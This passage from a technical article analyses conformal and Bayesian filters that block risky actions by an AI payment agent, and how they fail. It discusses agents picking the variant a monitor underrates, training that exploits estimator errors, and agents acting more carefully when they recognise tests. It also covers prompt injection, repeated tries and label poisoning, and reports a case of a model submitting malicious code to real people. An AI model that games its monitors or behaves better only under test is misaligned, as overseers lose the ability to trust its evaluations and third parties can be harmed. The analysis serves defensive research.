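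The combined filter needs exchangeability, even if the Bayesian bound alone did not. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026) corrects a Bayesian score for a change in how often each outcome occurs. Its intervals were shorter than those based on uncorrected scores, but all the methods it tested lost some coverage as the shift grew. The paper links this loss to estimating the shift from predicted labels instead of real ones. If fraudsters start using a new supplier's name in December, the threshold calibrated in spring no longer has a guarantee. The limit on each payment can still catch them, but only if the model includes a theory of that kind of fraud and gives it enough weight.

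## Attackers and agents that adapt to the filter

A fraudster who studies the filter can make future payments differ from past ones in whatever way most helps the fraud. An agent rewarded in training for getting actions approved can have the same effect. The table shows which premise, if any, each of four pressures breaks. Where the entry is "none", the bound still holds as stated but may offer little protection.

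| Method | Attacker chooses the inputs | Attacker tries repeatedly | Attacker corrupts labels or feedback | Agent recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Exchangeability | None for random tries, exchangeability for selected ones | Correct labels | Exchangeability |
| Weighted conformal methods | Stable chance of harm in each case | Known weights, if tries are selected | Correct labels | Known weights |
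| Adaptive conformal inference | None | None | Correct feedback | None, as it learns in deployment |
| Anytime-valid certificates | Independent draws or limited drift | The same, if tries are selected | Correct verdicts | Independent draws, if the labels come from tests |
| Bayesian bound | A theory that describes the attacker | An exact posterior | A theory of how the records arise | A theory in which tests differ from real work |

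### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Prompt injection gives an outsider some influence over what the agent proposes. In the calibration example, 40 of the 999 payments were harmful, and 9 of those scored below the threshold, so a harmful payment picked at random from that record passes 22.5% of the time. A fraudster who can choose the payment needs only one harmful payment that passes, and a 1% average over random cases doesn't rule that out.

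Reweighting doesn't help if the fraudster imitates honest suppliers. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a month to long-standing suppliers, 10 of them harmful, and the fraudster adds 200 false invoices that look like the rest. The company sees only 2% more payments of this kind, so their weights barely change. But the chance that such a payment is harmful rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, and the weights can't correct for that.

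The bound from adaptive conformal inference still holds, because it covers every sequence of payments, but it allows harm in bursts. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee for prediction sets on adversarial data. The guarantee is still an average over time, but the method has to meet its target separately for each threshold it uses, so it can't reach the target by alternating between two bad thresholds.

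The Bayesian bound of Bengio and colleagues covers every action at every moment, including one that an attacker designed. The true theory therefore has to describe the attacker, but only by giving the right chance of harm for the invoices that arrive. It need not predict which invoices the fraudster will send, because the proof works however the invoices came about, and the company can update the posterior using only the probability of each outcome given the invoice. If every theory on the list puts the risk of paying a long-standing supplier at 0.1%, the filter approves all 200 false invoices, however many complaints come in.

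### Repeated tries

If a harmful proposal has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance rises to 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. To keep the chance over 20 tries at 1%, the filter would have to limit the chance on each try to about 0.05%. If the tries are so alike that the filter passes either all 20 or none, the chance stays at 1%.

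The average guarantee still holds here, but it limits harm per proposal, and the attacker makes more proposals. The company can limit the number of tries, as Claude Code's auto mode does by handing over to a person after repeated blocks. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, stopping after three keeps the attacker's overall chance to 3.0%. The company could also calibrate on whole series of tries, as it can on whole runs, if it has at least 99 recorded series and future ones are exchangeable with them.

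Exchangeability fails when an agent generates many versions of an action and submits the one with the lowest score, because that version isn't typical. This search doesn't help the agent against a Bayesian filter with an exact posterior, but if the posterior is estimated, the agent can find versions whose risk the filter underestimates. Suppose every version has a true risk of 10%, the limit is 1%, and the errors in the estimated log-odds are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each version then has only a 0.8% chance of getting an estimate below the limit, but an agent that generates 100 versions has a 56% chance of finding one that does, and an agent that generates 1,000 is almost certain to.

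If the maximum error is known, a tighter limit can allow for it. Knowing only that the average error is small doesn't help, because an adaptive attacker or agent searches for actions where the error is large.

Training an agent against the score is a much longer search in which the agent also learns from each success. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to correct for a learned estimator's dangerous errors and how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them. With a conformal filter, the company can partly remedy this by finishing training, freezing the agent and only then collecting calibration actions from it. The certificate is then valid for that agent. However, if the agent has learned to find harmful actions that score the same as harmless ones, the filter can meet its budget only by blocking most of both.

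*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which concerns controllers for physical systems, keeps the old calibration data when the policy changes. It assumes that the new policy changes any score by at most *M* and shifts the threshold by *M*. For payments, the company would lower τ by *M*. The paper's 95% version uses Hoeffding's inequality, so a 1% budget would require about 15,000 calibration cases. Knowing *M* is harder than meeting that requirement, because training against the score in effect searches for large changes.

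### Corrupted labels and feedback

The ordinary rule sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among the harmful payments. Falsely labeling the ten lowest-scoring ones "harmless" changes only about 1% of the labels, but it moves the threshold up to the twentieth-lowest score and doubles expected harm from 1% to 2%.

A company that can limit the number of false labels to *k* can protect itself by letting at most 9 − *k* calibration payments labelled harmful pass, instead of 9. At most *k* more harmful payments can pass because they are mislabelled, so the true count is at most 9, and the threshold is no higher than the one correct labels would have given. The smallest calibration set that can certify a budget grows from 1/α − 1 payments to (*k* + 1)/α − 1. With four possible false labels, the limit falls from 9 to 5, and the smallest set for a 1% budget grows from 99 payments to 499.

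Attackers may also alter the recorded cases. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) covers changes to both inputs and labels by bounding how far those changes can move the calibration scores.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) aims instead to guarantee that poisoning can't change the prediction set for an individual case. The method assigns each calibration case to a group based only on the case itself, so inserting or deleting a case affects only one group. Each group produces its own threshold, and therefore its own prediction set. An outcome enters the final set only if enough of the groups' sets include it.

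In a test with 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups and a 90% coverage target, over 93% of the prediction sets provably would not lose any label if four calibration images were poisoned. This guarantee matters for a filter that blocks an action whenever "harmful" is in the set, because removing that label would let the action through. The guarantee covered far fewer sets when the training data was poisoned. With 100 classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, it held for only about 34% of sets when four training images were poisoned.

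Each group has to be large enough to calibrate on its own, so 22 groups and a 1% budget would need at least 2,178 payments. The proof that the method keeps its coverage on clean data also has a gap, because it treats the groups' votes as independent although they all concern the same new case. With very many groups of nine cases each, coverage would be about 77% instead of 90%. In the test, it was 90.2%.

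Because the company fixes the detector before it calibrates, poisoned training data can't break the ordinary average guarantee unless the attacker knows the calibration cases. Scholten and Günnemann note that such an attacker could manipulate training so that the detector behaves differently on those cases than on new ones.

Adaptive conformal inference limits only the harm that gets reported. If a fifth of frauds go unreported, a reported rate of 1% means a real rate of 1.25%. If a fraudster can hide every fraud, the threshold keeps loosening while the frauds succeed. With the settings used earlier, two false reports in a row close the filter, so an outsider who can file reports can stop the company's payments. The betting tests are also vulnerable to hidden harm, because a harmful payment that goes unreported adds to the wealth as if it had been safe. A Bayesian filter needs a theory that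 describes how the reports are corrupted, as in the earlier example of the faulty fraud log.

The per-role filter of Rahman and colleagues also relies on labels for each field's role. Violations in target fields (recipients and accounts) reached 1.9% when the researchers made 10% of those labels wrong, and 4.5% when they made 30% wrong. A filter with a single fixed threshold did worse, at 4.1% and 9.7%.

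### Agents that recognise a test

A company may calibrate its filter on test runs before letting the agent handle money. Suppose 5% of the payments the agent proposes in real work are harmful, but only 0.5% in tests, because the agent recognises when it is being tested and takes more care. A set of 999 test payments then contains about five harmful ones. The ordinary rule allows nine, so the filter lets every payment through, and the harm rate in real work is 5% even though the filter was certified to keep it to 1%.

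Models also make the opposite mistake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

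Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, in either direction. If 43% of a calibration set were affected, the true harm rate could in principle be up to 43 percentage points higher than measured.

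A Bayesian filter also can't learn from test data whether an agent is careful only in tests. Suppose that in one theory the agent is always careful, and in another, with a posterior of 1%, it is careful only in tests. Both theories predict the same test results, so a million clean test runs would leave the second at 1%. A cautious filter with a low cutoff may then block most real work because of the second theory.

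An accountant can build the calibration set by labelling a random sample of the agent's real proposals. If nothing shows the agent which proposals are in the sample, it cannot tell when it is being tested, and the calibration set comes from the same stream that the filter will handle. While the sample is being collected, a person has to approve each payment, or the company has to accept the harm from any bad payments that go through.

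### Allowing for small changes to the input

Some attackers can make only small changes to an input. Suppose none of these changes lowers a harmful action's risk score by more than *M*. The company calibrates a threshold τ̂ on ordinary data and then lowers it to τ̂ − *M*. If an altered action still passes, its score is below τ̂ − *M*, so the original action's score was below τ̂ and it would have passed at the calibrated threshold. The limit that calibration places on harm therefore still holds under attack.

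*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee of this type for prediction sets. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input to limit how much a small alteration can change the result. The guarantee holds against any attack that moves the input by at most a set distance.

Later work finds the limit in other ways. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes it with software that verifies neural networks, which also allows other measures of distance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) produces smaller prediction sets by protecting against most alterations instead of all of them, so it suits random noise better than deliberate attacks.

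The newest version, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, extends conformal risk control itself. Each case, old or new, gets one draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ before scoring. Calibration then uses a smaller budget,

$$\alpha' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where *r* is the greatest distance an attacker can move the input and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise doesn't disturb exchangeability, because every case gets it. An alteration of size *r* can raise a case's chance of causing a loss from *p* to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/σ). This function is concave, so the average over cases obeys the same limit, and an average of α′ without an attack becomes at most α with one.

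Small budgets shrink fast under this formula. If the possible alteration is half the size of the noise, a 1% budget becomes 0.24%, and with the 999 payments the filter can let one harmful payment pass instead of nine. If the alteration can be as large as the noise, the budget becomes 0.044%, and the company needs about 2,270 payments before the filter can let anything run. More noise would make the budget shrink less, but it also makes the detector less accurate.

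Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the rule to a related problem, quickly checking whether an attack could have changed a classifier's answer. The standard check runs the model about 2,000 times on noisy copies of the input. They calibrate theirs so that, on average, for at most 5% of all inputs, an attack changed the answer and the check still approved it. On a large image benchmark with very small alterations, the standard check approved 70% of images, and the quick one approved 56% with 51 runs of the model. With alterations about three and a half times as large, the figures were 55% and 29%.

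The results on text are more relevant to an agent that reads emails. The table shows the share of news articles that each check approved when an attacker could insert a given number of tokens (words or parts of words).

| Tokens inserted | Standard check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

A prompt injection may be several sentences long, far outside this range. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the distribution of ordinary inputs and that every altered input started as one of them, but an attacker can write a false invoice from scratch.

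Randomness brings back the problem of repeated tries. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) points out that an attacker can break the coverage guarantee if the noise stays fixed. With fresh noise for every input, the same proposal gets a new chance to pass each time it is submitted. The guarantee covers only one of those tries, so the company still needs to limit them.

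A filter can also base its score only on information an attacker doesn't control. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this for network traffic by scoring only features that the attacker's changes don't affect. The score then stays the same, so *M* is zero and the guarantee needs no margin. For payments, such a score could use the company's purchase orders and the bank account it has on file. It would miss any fraud that shows up only in the invoice.

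### Calibrating on attacks

If the company has labelled examples of a new attack, it can recalibrate on them. Rahman and colleagues tried this with attacks that their detector recognised poorly. The chance that the detector gave a violated field a higher score than a harmless one fell from 76% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. A threshold kept from the earlier attacks let violations through in 4.8% of target fields on average, against a 2% budget, and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the per-role filter on the new attacks reduced violations to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields, or 64% with a detector better suited to the attack.

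The new certificate covers attacks exchangeable with those in the new calibration set. If an attacker sees the updated filter and changes method again, the resulting attacks are not covered until the company has collected and labelled another set.

Rahman and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose the least detectable of several successful attacks, from families absent from the calibration data. With the same 2% budget, a fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, while the per-role filter let through none. They report that the per-role filter stayed within the budget, but they don't present this as a certificate, because selected attacks from new families aren't exchangeable with the calibration data.

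Conformal calibration may have contributed little to that result. A separate experiment compared filters under eight changes of attack or model, with a 2% budget and 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average share of the eight conditions in which each filter stayed within budget.

| Filter | With the old thresholds | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all fields, fixed | 65.6% | – |
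| One threshold for all fields, conformal | 57.5% | – |
| One threshold per role, fixed | 100% | 89.4% |
| One threshold per role, conformal | 100% | 97.5% |

When the filters kept their old thresholds, all of the improvement came from using a separate threshold for each role, whether or not conformal calibration had set those thresholds. Calibration helped once the thresholds were fitted to the new data, and only these recalibrated filters have a guarantee. They exceeded the budget slightly more often than filters with the old thresholds, probably because the old thresholds had been stricter than necessary.

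The per-role filter's strictness may also explain its perfect score against the selective attacker. In the main comparison, it blocked or changed more than four times as many harmless fields as the fixed threshold, which affected 6.6% of them. The attacker was also fairly weak. It picked from a handful of recorded attacks, had no influence over the calibration data, and didn't use automated optimisation to improve its prompts.
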